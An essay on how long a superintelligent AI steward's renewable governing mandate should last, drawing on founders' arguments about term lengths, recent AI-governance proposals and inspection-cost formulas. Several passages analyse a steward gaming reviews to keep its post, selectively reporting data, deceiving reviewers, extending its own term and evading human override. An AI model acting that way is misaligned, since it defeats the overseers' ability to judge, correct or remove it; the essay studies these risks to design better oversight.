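# How Long a Superintelligent Steward's Renewable Mandate Should Last

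## What a renewable mandate is and what its length decides

A renewable mandate is a grant of power that ends on a stated date unless the people who granted it extend it. Many public officials hold power on these terms. People might one day give control of a defined part of government, on the same terms, to an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than themselves. They would then have to decide how long the mandate should last.

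The steward considered here is a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any person or human institution at nearly all intellectual work. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper on whether machines could become persons in law, uses a similar definition and treats superintelligence as hypothetical. But in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the technology still had not mastered driving, which most 17-year-olds can learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) covers the exchange and notes that researchers have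 no agreed threshold for superintelligence. Even if Musk is right, no such system has yet governed anything.

A *steward* is a superintelligence to which people have given defined governing powers to use on humanity's behalf. Suppose several countries share a river basin, cannot agree on how much water each may draw, and let a steward decide. Their treaty contains the steward's *mandate*, which is the grant of powers with its limits and end date. The mandate might let the steward set each district's yearly water quota but bar it from taxes, courts and policing. The *term* is the time from the start of the mandate, or from its last renewal, to the next date on which people must decide whether to renew it. *Renewal* is the human decision on that date to extend the mandate, change it or let it end.

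Before the countries decide whether to renew the mandate, they need a *review*, in which they gather and weigh evidence about the steward's conduct, such as well levels, crop losses, complaints and the reasons the steward gave at the time. The review can go only as fast as people can work, because hydrologists have to read the wells, auditors have to check the readings, and legislatures have to debate. The *review time* is the shortest time in which people can do this properly. If a term is shorter than that, the countries have to decide on renewal without an adequate review.

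### The argument over handing power to AI

Most of the present debate is about whether anyone should make such a grant at all. In *Against Against Handover*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses "handoverism" for the view that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well. An *aligned* AI is one that tries to do what the people it serves want and need. Alexander thinks of the state as a provider of services such as coordination and public order, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or presidents from automation if machines come to provide these services better than people do. In one of his five scenarios, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president of the United States against human candidates. If the AI won, it would hold an office with a fixed term, and so would in effect be a steward.

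Senior figures at the large AI companies have publicly rejected the idea. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who points out that advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions for millennia. Amodei argues that even if the promise were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. A renewable mandate partly answers this objection, because people decide again at each renewal date, but only if they have a real choice. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further on 30 November 2026, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that if building superintelligence meant people would lose control of their own future, the company would prefer not to build it.

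Power could also pass to AI without anyone granting it. Dean Ball describes this possibility in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. Firms whose AI systems outdo their human managers have a strong incentive to get the managers out of the way, and competition could spread the practice through the whole economy until people had lost their primacy. A mandate with an end date differs from this drift in at least one respect, because someone has written down what power has passed and when people must review it.

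### Five conditions, and no interval

Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, has written a formal definition of something very like a steward. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, calls it "bounded superintelligent authority" and sets five conditions, all of which an arrangement has to meet:

1. An artificial system holds a defined role within a structure of several levels of government, and its cognitive capabilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of domains that matter to governing.
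2. A constitution limits the system's authority to a specified domain. Rost's examples are resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks and verifying compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Override mechanisms in the constitution permit human institutions to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
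5. The arrangement undergoes mandatory periodic reauthorization.

The river-basin steward fits because its mandate covers one coordination problem, the countries keep the rest of their powers, and reauthorization is the same thing as renewal. Rost has the lower levels of government reauthorize the mandate, but he doesn't say how often, so a vote every month or every century would satisfy his fifth condition.

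Rost had no particular need to specify a length, because his aim was to compare the idea with political theory. He does not claim that any arrangement meeting his definition is feasible or desirable, and his verdict is largely negative, partly because he expects the human checks on such a system to fail together. But anyone who wanted to build one would have to replace his word "periodic" with a number.

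### One year or ten

The number sets four things: how often people judge the steward, how long an error can run, how often the process disrupts government, and how often there is a date worth gaming. To see how, put the river-basin steward on a one-year term and then on a ten-year term, and suppose that a review takes three months. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

Over ten years, the countries review the steward ten times if its term is one year and once if its term is ten. Frequent reviews give them more chances to correct mistakes, but each adds only a year of evidence. Twelve months of well readings may not be enough to tell an over-generous quota from a dry winter, though reviewers in the fourth year can also use the readings from the first three. False alarms are probably the greater danger of annual reviews, since the countries have ten chances to turn against a blameless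 steward after a bad harvest. Reviewers at the end of a ten-year term have a long record, but nobody can say with much confidence how the basin would have fared without the steward's quotas. Rost raises the same difficulty. He allows that people who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning might still judge it by its track record, but they would need a credible picture of what would have happened otherwise, and the system's own interventions make that harder to form.

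Suppose that three months into its first term, the steward makes an honest mistake: it adopts a model that overstates how fast rain refills the aquifer, and it licenses more pumping than the aquifer can sustain. *Exposure time* is how long an error does harm before a review finds it. If every review finds every error, the exposure time here is nine months with a one-year term and nine years and nine months with a ten-year term. For errors that begin at random times, it averages half the term, which is six months or five years. Real reviews miss some errors, which then continue into the next term. Each miss exposes the countries to another year of harm with the one-year term and another ten years with the ten-year term.

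During a review, farmers put off planting orchards because they don't know who will set next year's quota, ministries draw up plans for taking the job back, and the steward may hold off on anything large. If each review disrupts the basin for three months, the basin is disrupted 25 percent of the time under the one-year term and 2.5 percent under the ten-year term. Some of this disruption is useful, because a ministry that draws up a fallback plan every year is more likely to have one that works.

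*Gaming* means behaving so as to pass a review rather than to serve the purpose the review checks. Any review measures some things and leaves others out, and Rost expects a superintelligence to be able to anticipate and shape the measures by which people assess it. A steward might game a review even out of a sincere belief that the basin does better with it than without it. Suppose the aquifer needs a deep cut in pumping that will ruin this year's crop but bring benefits in five years. On a one-year term, the cut will look like a failure at each of the next few renewals, so a steward that wants to stay has a reason to keep putting it off. On a ten-year term, it can make the cut in the first year and show a recovered aquifer in the tenth. The longer term gives the steward fewer reviews to game but more reason to game each one, because passing gets it ten more years instead of one. It isn't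 obvious which term produces more gaming overall.

Of the four effects, judging and exposure mostly favour short terms, disruption favours long ones, and it is unclear which gaming favours. The best length depends on how fast errors grow and how burdensome each review is, a tradeoff that can be modelled mathematically.

The example also assumes that the steward stays the same, but AI systems change. Researchers often express the pace of change as a *doubling time*, the time it takes for a measured quantity to double, such as the length of task an AI can complete. If some capability doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold during a one-year term and about a millionfold during a ten-year term. Few trends last that long, but if the mandate allows upgrades, the system up for renewal after ten years may still have little in common with the one the countries appointed.

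### Why people who can dismiss the steward still need a date

Rost's fourth condition lets human institutions suspend or dissolve the authority, and his fifth requires them to reauthorize it. Why should people who can dismiss the steward at any time also set a term?

Even if people can dismiss the steward at any time, a fixed term sets a date by which they must decide whether to keep it. With only a power of dismissal, the steward stays until somebody musters the votes to remove it, whereas with an end date it leaves if nobody musters the votes to keep it. British governments are subject to both rules. The House of Commons can bring down a government with a vote of no confidence, and a general election must be held about every five years at the latest. The difference could be larger for a steward than for a cabinet, because doubts about the steward would tend to be diffuse and technical,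 perhaps no country would want to be the one to reopen the treaty, and the water would keep flowing in the meantime.

How much a mandate's length matters depends on the treaty's renewal rule. If the treaty extends the mandate automatically whenever the countries fail to agree, a one-year term differs little from a ten-year term. If instead the mandate lapses without unanimous consent, a single country can end it by refusing, and a one-year term gives that country the chance every year. The countries could also provide for an *event-triggered review*, which starts when a stated event occurs or a threshold is reached, such as wells falling below a marked level, whatever the date.

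The length of the term matters less if people can actually dismiss the steward before it ends. If they watch the steward closely and could remove it within a week, a ten-year term is much less alarming, because they don't have to wait for renewal to act on what they see. If they can act only on renewal dates, the term is the longest they may have to wait. But setting a term doesn't make people able to dismiss the steward. Refusing renewal and dismissing it midway both require people to switch it off and manage without it.

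### What has to hold for the length to matter

Everything so far assumes that the steward broadly tries to serve its mandate. Rost makes the same assumption, which he calls minimal alignment, and says his governance framework is moot if nobody has solved alignment at the relevant level of capability. A superintelligence with purposes of its own would understand its reviewers far better than they understood it, and could present a clean record after one year as easily as after ten. A steward that broadly tries to serve its mandate could still make honest mistakes, follow a badly drafted mandate, or favour whatever the reviewers measure, and a review might catch these problems.

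The other assumption is that people can in fact end the mandate, and it is more openly doubted. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks it unlikely that people could control an AI a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Rost points out that a formal power to override the system is of little use if people lack the practical capacity to exercise it, and he knows of no demonstrated way to build constraints that a superintelligence could not get around. He leaves open that such a system might come to accept correction through its own reasoning. OpenAI proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, and relaxing the limit as safety techniques and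 human capabilities improve. That would make the assumption safer but the steward less capable.

The length of the term matters little if the steward can deceive its reviewers or if people cannot remove it. In the first case, it will pass its reviews however often they are held. In the second, it can stay in place after the treaty says its term has ended.

A mandate's length may also affect whether people remain able to end it. Rost expects the routine work of a superintelligent authority to gradually displace the governments beneath it as its better performance becomes clear. In the river basin, the ministries' own hydrologists could retire or find other work within ten years, and a country that can no longer set a quota by itself would find it hard to refuse renewal. This favours short terms, though an annual review that everyone expects to end in renewal may not maintain these skills.

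### Borrowed evidence

No superintelligence has held a mandate, so nobody has observed a renewal or compared terms of different lengths, and all the evidence is indirect. Some of it consists of the term lengths people have proposed and their arguments for them. Mathematical models give exact answers, but for worlds much simpler than the real one. Natural experiments, in which chance or a change in the law gave some human officials longer terms than others, show how term length affects people rather than superintelligences. Histories of mandates that came up for renewal show how often the people in charge actually refused, though many other things were going on in those cases. Tests of present AI models are relevant to gaming because some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, but none of these models is a steward. Finally, measurements of pace let us compare how fast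 AI changes with how long people need to review it.

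## Term lengths that have been proposed, and the reasons given

People have proposed terms ranging from three days to two hundred years for holders of great power. The older proposals are for magistrates, legislators and presidents, and the newer ones are for AI. All of them rest on argument, so each is only as good as the reason behind it. Some of the reasons depend on the office-holder being a person, who has ambitions, needs time to learn the work and eventually dies. Others apply to any holder of power, or concern the people who grant it.

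### More power, shorter term

The French political philosopher Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) that the more power an office carries, the shorter its term must be. He reported that most lawgivers had settled on a year. He thought a longer term was dangerous and a shorter one went against the nature of government, because nobody would run even a household under such a limit. The republic of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, changed its chief magistrate every month, its other officers every week and the governor of its castle every day. But he thought this could happen only in a small republic with formidable neighbours, who might easily corrupt such minor officials.

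Forty years later James Madison used the same rule to defend the two-year term that the proposed United States constitution gave to members of the House of Representatives. In *The Federalist 52* (1788), which scholars generally attribute to him, Madison calls it a well-founded maxim that, other things being equal, the greater the power, the shorter its duration should be. He argues that the House could safely have a longer term than an unwatched body with full legislative power, because it would hold only part of that power and other legislatures would watch it.

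A steward that broadly tries to serve its mandate would lack the ambition that both writers feared. Greater power would still be a reason for a shorter term, because a more powerful steward's honest mistakes do more harm. If the average error lasts half a term and does harm in proportion to the steward's power, doubling the power and halving the term leaves the total harm from errors about the same. The river-basin countries could apply this to each power separately, giving the steward ten years to advise on quotas but only two to impose them.

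Neither writer could derive a specific term length from the rule. Madison wrote that the necessary frequency of elections did not appear "susceptible of any precise calculation", and he looked to experience instead. Britain had lengthened its parliaments from three years to seven. In Ireland one parliament had sat for the whole reign of George II, about 35 years by Madison's count. Terms in the American colonies had varied from one year to seven, and Virginia, which he believed had held elections only every seven years, was the first to resist Britain. Madison thought seven years too long, and he wanted to show only that people had kept their liberty under terms much longer than two years. That is a fair use of the examples, but they can't show which term is best, because places with different terms also differed in nearly everything else.

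### Why a year?

Many Americans thought elections should be held every year, and a common saying held that "where annual elections end, tyranny begins". Madison mocked the saying in *The Federalist 53* (1788). He wrote that nobody would claim a natural connection between the sun or the seasons and how long human virtue can bear the temptations of power. Connecticut and Rhode Island held elections every six months and South Carolina every two years, and he thought it would be hard to show that this fourfold difference had made any of them freer or better governed.

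Madison found one good reason for one-year terms. The British Parliament could change any law, including the one that fixed its own term, and it had used that power to replace three-year terms with seven-year ones. The change also applied to the sitting members, who stayed four years longer than the voters had elected them for. People with no higher law to protect them needed a simple, familiar term, so that everyone would notice if their rulers extended it. Americans would have a constitution that Congress could not alter, so Madison argued that two-year terms fixed there were safer than one-year terms that a government could change.

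The argument applies to a steward almost unchanged. The countries should worry more about who can change the term than about whether it is one year or two. If the steward could extend its own term, or persuade a standing committee to extend it between renewals, the term set in the treaty would do little to limit it. A round number also helps a little, because farmers who know that the countries vote every fourth spring will notice if a vote doesn't happen.

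### Time to learn the work, and nerve to do it

Madison argued for two-year terms because he thought a legislator's term should bear some proportion to the practical knowledge the work requires, part of which people can gain only by doing it. If one year was enough for the affairs of a single state, he reasoned, two were justified for the whole union, which had different laws in every state and foreign trade to regulate. He expected the work to become easier to learn as records built up and new members could read what earlier ones had done.

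A superintelligence could presumably read every statute and well log in the basin before its first day, so its own learning time would hardly matter. Its reviewers would still need time to learn. Madison warned that the more new members an assembly has, and the less its members know, the more easily they fall into traps. The same goes for legislators conducting their first review of a steward that has already been through several. If the term is ten years and most legislators serve for less, hardly anyone at a renewal will have taken part in the last one. Madison's proportion still makes sense for a steward, but it should tie the length of the term to the time people need to learn to judge the steward.

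He also noticed that a term can be too short to punish cheating. A candidate who took a seat unlawfully could expect to hold it for much of a one-year term before an inquiry removed him, so the threat of an inquiry did little to deter him. Suppose the river-basin steward won renewal by reporting only the wells that made it look good, and auditors needed fourteen months to prove it. On a one-year term, the steward would have been renewed again before anyone had the proof. A longer term leaves time to act on the proof, but only if people can remove the steward before the term ends.

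At the Constitutional Convention in June 1787, Hamilton recommended that the chief executive serve for life on good behaviour. Durante, in *The Federalist Papers, Part 4*, remarks that nobody would guess this from Hamilton's later defence of the four-year presidency. In that defence, *The Federalist 71* (1788), Hamilton names two benefits of duration in office, the executive's personal firmness in using his powers and the stability of his system of administration. He bases the first on a "general principle of human nature", that people care about what they hold in proportion to how securely they hold it. He admired leaders who had "saved the people from very fatal consequences of their own mistakes" and risked their displeasure to do it. The modern article *Federalist No. 71* quotes this passage but argues that long tenure may not be enough by itself to produce an energetic public service,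 at least in safety regulation.

There is no reason to expect a principle of human nature to hold for a steward. Its designers might be able to make it care as much about the last week of a one-year term as about the first week of a ten-year one. A longer term would still help if the steward put off painful cuts to stay in post, as it does with presidents. Firmness is also riskier in a steward, because voters can roughly follow what a stubborn president is doing but may have no way to tell whether a superintelligence that resists public anger is saving them from a mistake or ignoring a fair complaint.

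Hamilton's second reason, stability, applies in full because it matters to people whoever governs them. But rules can be stable even if the steward's term is short. The treaty could set a quota schedule for ten years and put the steward up for renewal every two, with any new steward bound by the existing schedule.

Hamilton's first preference was for the president to serve for life, on good behaviour. A steward appointed on those terms might never leave office, whereas a human president would serve a few decades at most.

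### Nineteen years, from a table of deaths

Thomas Jefferson actually calculated a number. Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), asked whether one generation has the right to bind another, and worked out how long any public commitment may last:

1. He starts from a principle that he takes to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it yields without owning it outright.
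2. It follows that nobody can by natural right burden land with debts beyond his own lifetime. If people could do this, one man might use up the yield of several generations to come.
3. A whole generation is in the same position as one man. Suppose that everyone in it turns 21 on the same day and dies 34 years later, the average further life of a 21-year-old at the time. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for one.
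4. Real generations overlap, because people die and come of age every day. The limit is therefore constant, and runs from the date of a commitment until most of the people who were adults on that date have died.
5. To find its length, Jefferson used the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births each year, and the same ages at death, would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

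Jefferson applied a 19-year limit first to public debts and then to everything else a legislature does. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time, and that anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and not by right.

Jefferson's argument depends on the deaths of the people who grant the power, so it doesn't matter that the office-holder is immortal. If the argument works for a constitution, it works for a steward's mandate. But it sets only a maximum term and doesn't show which shorter term is best. A one-year mandate and an eighteen-year mandate both pass Jefferson's test. The maximum also rises as people live longer. If everybody lived to exactly 81, a society of constant size would have its adults spread evenly between 21 and 81, and half of them would be dead after 30 years.

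Jefferson also argues that a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date. He says it might be if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But the people cannot all assemble, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them, so a law of limited duration is "much more manageable" than one that needs a repeal. The same reasoning explains why people who can dismiss a steward at any time still benefit from a date on which they must decide.

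### The trouble with expiry

Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790). He called the idea a great one but doubted that it would work in ordinary politics. Part of his answer is about fairness between generations. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. His other objections are about what happens on the expiry date, and they bear directly on a renewable mandate.

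If a government ended unless the people actively renewed it, there might be a period with nobody in charge. Regular revision might also create factions that would not otherwise exist. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would lapse with them, and Madison expected violent struggles between those who wanted to restore the old arrangement and those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as expiry approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and give the shrewd an advantage.

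Jefferson had argued that laws should lapse by themselves because obstruction makes them hard to repeal. Madison replied that the same obstruction makes them hard to renew, so factions could block the continuation of a good law, and he thought this risked anarchy. His solution was tacit assent, the doctrine that people consent to established laws as long as they don't positively object.

Madison's objections to expiring laws depend on how much people rely on an office, not on who holds it, and people might rely on a steward more than on any government of his time. However, a steward's mandate need not work like Jefferson's expiring laws. When the mandate lapses, the steward can lose the power to set new quotas while its existing quotas stay in force until somebody replaces them. Madison also mentions another remedy, new acts that "regularly" anticipate the end of the term, and the countries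 could likewise vote a year before the mandate runs out. Tacit assent would be the worst choice for a steward, because a mandate that continues whenever nobody objects is not renewable in any useful sense.

Madison's objections therefore count against very short terms, since each expiry brings the same trouble however long the term was, and short terms expire more often. They don't show that long terms are safe, because the gap after a failed renewal is worse the longer people have relied on the steward.

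### Holding power until people know better

Some people online have suggested a guardian AI with a built-in term of office, after which humanity could choose a different model or none. Like Rost, they don't say how long the term should be. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagines a system that would have to hand over power to an AI more intelligent than itself within 200 years. The system would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its job would be to keep dangerous technology in check while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, his word for a runaway growth of intelligence far beyond the human level.

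Goertzel calls the 200 years "a somewhat arbitrary number inserted for convenience of discussion". He favours a long term because the problem is hard and people need time to solve it. If they solved it after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he thinks this would be no great loss if the Nanny were working well. If they hadn't solved it after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for handing over control. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel 2012) considers a Nanny that would forestall the Singularity permanently, or else delay it until humanity understands how to do it well. In that later version, the length of the term depends entirely on a condition. The argument that people need time also applies to a steward, since it concerns how fast people learn, but it supports a condition much better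 than a date.

Goertzel also answers Montesquieu's fear of power. He argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a general law of intelligent systems, so a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. If he is right, the common worry that a steward will get worse the longer it holds office is no longer a reason for short terms. But a steward with fixed goals would also keep any mistakes its makers put into them. Goertzel would require the steward to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, though he admits that it might misread that requirement too. When he imagines somebody spotting a fatal flaw soon after launch, with no way to undo it, he replies only "Oops". A 200-year term without reviews leaves an exposure time of up to 200 years, even if the steward never becomes corrupt.

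The Nanny would also have a mandate to help abolish involuntary death. If it succeeded, most of the people who had agreed to it would still be alive in 200 years, so Jefferson's limit on the term would no longer apply.

The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, proposes a much shorter wait. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which a group of democratic countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The treaty's founding arrangement is explicitly interim, and the members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If anyone disputes whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides.

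The draft limits the life of a human organisation, which could indirectly limit an AI's authority too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become the world's government in practice, because its board would control systems that nobody else could match. It therefore recommends a time-bound structure for the project, arguing that designing a good world government after AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better once they have thought for longer and have AGI and superintelligence to help them.

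Montesquieu describes an ancient version of this idea. Decrees of the Roman Senate had the force of law for a year and became permanent only if the people ratified them, and he approved of giving a law a trial before establishing it. For a steward, such a trial would mean a short first term, and longer ones only after a good record. But MacAskill's version has a weakness that the Roman one didn't, because people would draft the permanent arrangement with help from the kind of system it is supposed to govern. A steward that advised on its own next mandate would have a conflict of interest even if it meant well.

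MacAskill argues for an interim stage without explaining why it should last five years, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The stage is meant largely to let the members use AGI's help in settling the definitive arrangements, but the outer limit of 2045, 19 years after the draft, could prevent that. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have two years to learn from it instead of five. If it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to decide without it. Perhaps the date is there to stop them from putting off the decision forever by disputing whether AGI exists.

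### What happened to Intelsat's interim arrangement

MacAskill took the interim stage from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes this history. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. These gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, made the American company COMSAT the system's manager, and committed the signatories to negotiating definitive terms later. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

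Talks on the definitive agreements opened in February 1969. After repeated conferences and working groups, the members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems. So the United States, the strongest member, lost power when the temporary arrangement ended, even though it had tried to make that arrangement last as long as possible.

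Intelsat is only one case, but it is a useful check on MacAskill's five-year term. Its definitive agreements took effect four years after talks opened. At that pace, the members of an AGI project would have to start negotiating within a year of reaching AGI, when they would have learned very little from it. COMSAT's handover lasted until 1979, six years after the new terms took effect, so a country that planned to replace a steward on the last day of its term would want to begin well before then.

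The circumstances that made Intelsat's promise credible may not recur with a steward. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak terms early in return for a second negotiation in which they would be stronger. They add that if American dominance in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to make such a trade. People bargaining over a steward's mandate could instead grow weaker at every renewal, as the steward improves and their own experts leave. This is a reason to hold the first serious renewal early, while people can still bargain.

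### Seventy-two hours

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, proposes an emergency office that either a person or an AI could hold. A cryptographic key gives one holder operational authority for exactly 72 hours. Two oversight bodies must each approve its use by a two-thirds majority, and everyone who votes yes gives up any institutional role until the outcome is known. The key goes to a randomly chosen member of a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates. The holder cannot rewrite the charter, alter the records, extend the 72 hours or give orders that outlast them. Within 24 hours of expiry, the holder must answer to an inquiry into whether the response was proportionate.

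Assis models the office on the Roman dictatorship, which was limited to six months. Following Machiavelli, he attributes the office's safety to its constraints rather than to Roman virtue, and he wants the holder's character to be irrelevant. This reason for a short term should apply to an AI more easily than the others because it assumes nothing about human nature, but it does assume that the constraints hold. The 72-hour limit would not stop a superintelligence that could get around the cryptography or persuade the people running it to issue another key.

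Three days is also a long time for a system that works much faster than people. Another of Assis's rules protects the public during that time by blocking any decision unless the system has already computed a way to undo it at no greater cost than the decision itself. A somewhat longer term might do little harm with that rule in place, but even three hours could be too long without it. Assis doesn't derive the 72-hour figure, and he leaves open how serious a crisis must be before anyone can activate the office.

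### How far the numbers really disagree

Goertzel's 200 years are about 24,000 times as long as Assis's 72 hours, but the two offices have little in common. The lengths look less scattered beside the jobs they are for:

| Length | Proposed by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Assis | Dealing with one emergency |
| One year | Montesquieu, reporting the usual choice | Ordinary magistracies in a republic |
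| Two years | Publius (Madison) | Making federal law |
| Four years | Publius (Hamilton) | Running the executive |
| Up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 | Forethought | Governing an AGI project until members agree on something better |
| 19 years at most | Jefferson | Any law, debt or constitution |
| 200 years | Goertzel | Guarding humanity until it can handle superintelligence |

Montesquieu argued that the length of an office's term should depend on its job as well as its power. Rome appointed a dictator for a single affair, usually a sudden emergency, so the office could be brief. Venice made the office of state inquisitor permanent because plotters among the nobility could suspend a scheme and resume it later, and one person's ambition could become a family's. If the inquisitors had served only for short, publicly known periods, conspirators could have waited them out. A steward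 whose job was to stop people from secretly building dangerous weapons would face the same problem at every gap in its mandate. That is a reason to avoid gaps, but the steward could still be reviewed if the office were permanent and its holder came up for renewal every few years.

Proposed terms differ even when the jobs are similar. Goertzel and MacAskill both want an arrangement that holds until people know better, but Goertzel allows 200 years and MacAskill about five. Goertzel, writing in 2011, imagined slow human research under the Nanny's protection, while MacAskill expects AGI and superintelligence to help with the thinking. At the end of the term, Goertzel's Nanny hands over to a more intelligent AI, while MacAskill's members hand over to a constitution of their own making. Goertzel's longer wait is easier to accept if people expect to give up control anyway.

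The river-basin steward does ordinary administration, so the closest precedents are the one-, two- and four-year terms of magistrates, legislators and presidents. Of the arguments for those terms, only Madison's argument about learning could be turned into a figure for the basin, provided that people apply it to their own learning. The figure would depend on how long a change in pumping takes to show up in the wells, and how long hydrologists then need to decide whether the steward caused it. If that takes three years in total, the countries would have to vote before the results were available under a one-year term.

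## Models of the best interval between reviews

A three-year term might give the river-basin countries time to learn whether the steward's quotas are working. But an honest mistake could do harm throughout the term, and that harm might outweigh the benefit of a better-informed vote. One way to choose the term is to write a formula for each kind of loss and find the length that makes the total smallest. Engineers have done this since the 1960s for machines that can break without anyone noticing, and economists have done something similar for employees, regulated firms and elected governments.

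### The basic formula

Suppose that each renewal costs c, which covers the auditors' work and the disruption to farmers and ministries. Errors begin at random, λ of them in an average year, and each does harm at a rate of h a year until the next review finds it. If the term is T years, the costs are as follows:

1. The countries renew once every T years, so renewals cost them c/T a year.
2. The exposure time of an error averages half the term, so an average error does hT/2 of harm.
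3. λ errors begin each year, so errors cost λhT/2 a year.
4. The total is c/T + λhT/2 a year. A longer term saves on renewals and loses on errors, and the total is lowest where a slightly longer term would save exactly as much as it lost. This happens when c/T² = λh/2.

Solving for T gives

best T = √(2c/(λh)).

As an invented example, suppose that one renewal costs 1 unit (c = 1), the steward makes one error every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and each error costs 20 units for every year it lasts (h = 20). The best term is then exactly one year. The countries spend 1 unit a year on renewals and lose 1 unit a year to errors, and the two costs are always equal at the best term. With a ten-year term, they would spend only 0.1 units a year on renewals but lose 10 to errors, so the total would be about five times as high.

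Because of the square root, moderate mistakes in the estimates add little to the total cost. If the countries thought errors were four times rarer than they are, they would choose a two-year term instead of one year, and the total cost would be 25 percent higher than necessary. But nobody has a record of a superintelligence's errors, so a guess at λ could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The term would then be ten times too long or too short, and the total cost about five times what it needed to be.

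The value of c can include the risk of false alarms. Suppose that each renewal carries a 5 percent risk that the countries dismiss a blameless steward, and that such a dismissal causes a loss equal to that of 60 renewals. This adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 to c, raising it from 1 to 4, and the best term doubles to two years.

### A formula for machines

The formula comes from the theory of inspecting machines. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) sets out the theory's best-known model and credits it to Barlow and his colleagues. In this model, a machine fails at a random time, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and so does each unit of time between the failure and its discovery. Inspections are perfect, take no time and do the machine no harm, and the calculation ends when one of them finds the failure. Nakagawa (1980) notes that Barlow and Proschan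 also minimised the cost per unit of time for a machine that engineers renew after each failure. This version is closer to the case of a steward that stays in office after people correct it.

The exact schedule in Barlow's model takes trial and error to compute. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) approximates it by treating inspections as a continuous rate per year. Kaio and Osaki refined the approximation and tested it on a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Their schedule cost less than half a percent more than the exact one. They make the number of inspections per year proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, which gives the same spacing as the formula above when the rate is constant. If an upgrade made the steward four times as likely to err, the countries should therefore halve the term until its error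 rate came back down.

They also consider inspections that sometimes miss a failure or report one that isn't there. When the failure rate is constant, the best schedule then has a long first interval followed by shorter, equal ones. The first can be longer because the machine works when it starts, whereas later an earlier inspection may have missed a failure. This reason doesn't carry over to a new steward, whose mandate might contain a drafting error from the first day.

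Some methods for choosing an interval need less information. Keller's paper includes a schedule that keeps the worst case as mild as possible when nobody knows the probability of failure. Engineers working for the US Federal Railroad Administration (1996) started from a tolerated level of failure instead of a cost. Their procedure gives the longest interval at which, with a stated level of confidence, no more than a certain percentage of the units in service will have failed. The countries could likewise decide to tolerate an undetected error 5 percent of the time. If the steward made one error every ten years, and each went undetected for half a term on average, the term would again be one year. This method needs no figure for harm or for the cost of a renewal, but it still needs an error rate. The railway engineers could estimate theirs by counting failures among many similar units, but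 the countries would have only one steward to observe.

### Errors whose harm grows

The basic formula assumes that an error does harm at a steady rate. But if the steward made a mistake in a model and used that model for more and more decisions, the harm would rise every month. Suppose the harm from each error starts at a rate of h and grows at a rate of g a year. An error that runs for a years then does h(e^(ga) − 1)/g of harm altogether. Averaging over errors that begin at every point in the term gives a yearly total of

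c/T + λh[(e^(gT) − 1)/(g²T) − 1/g],

which is lowest when

e^x(x − 1) + 1 = cg²/(λh), where x = gT.

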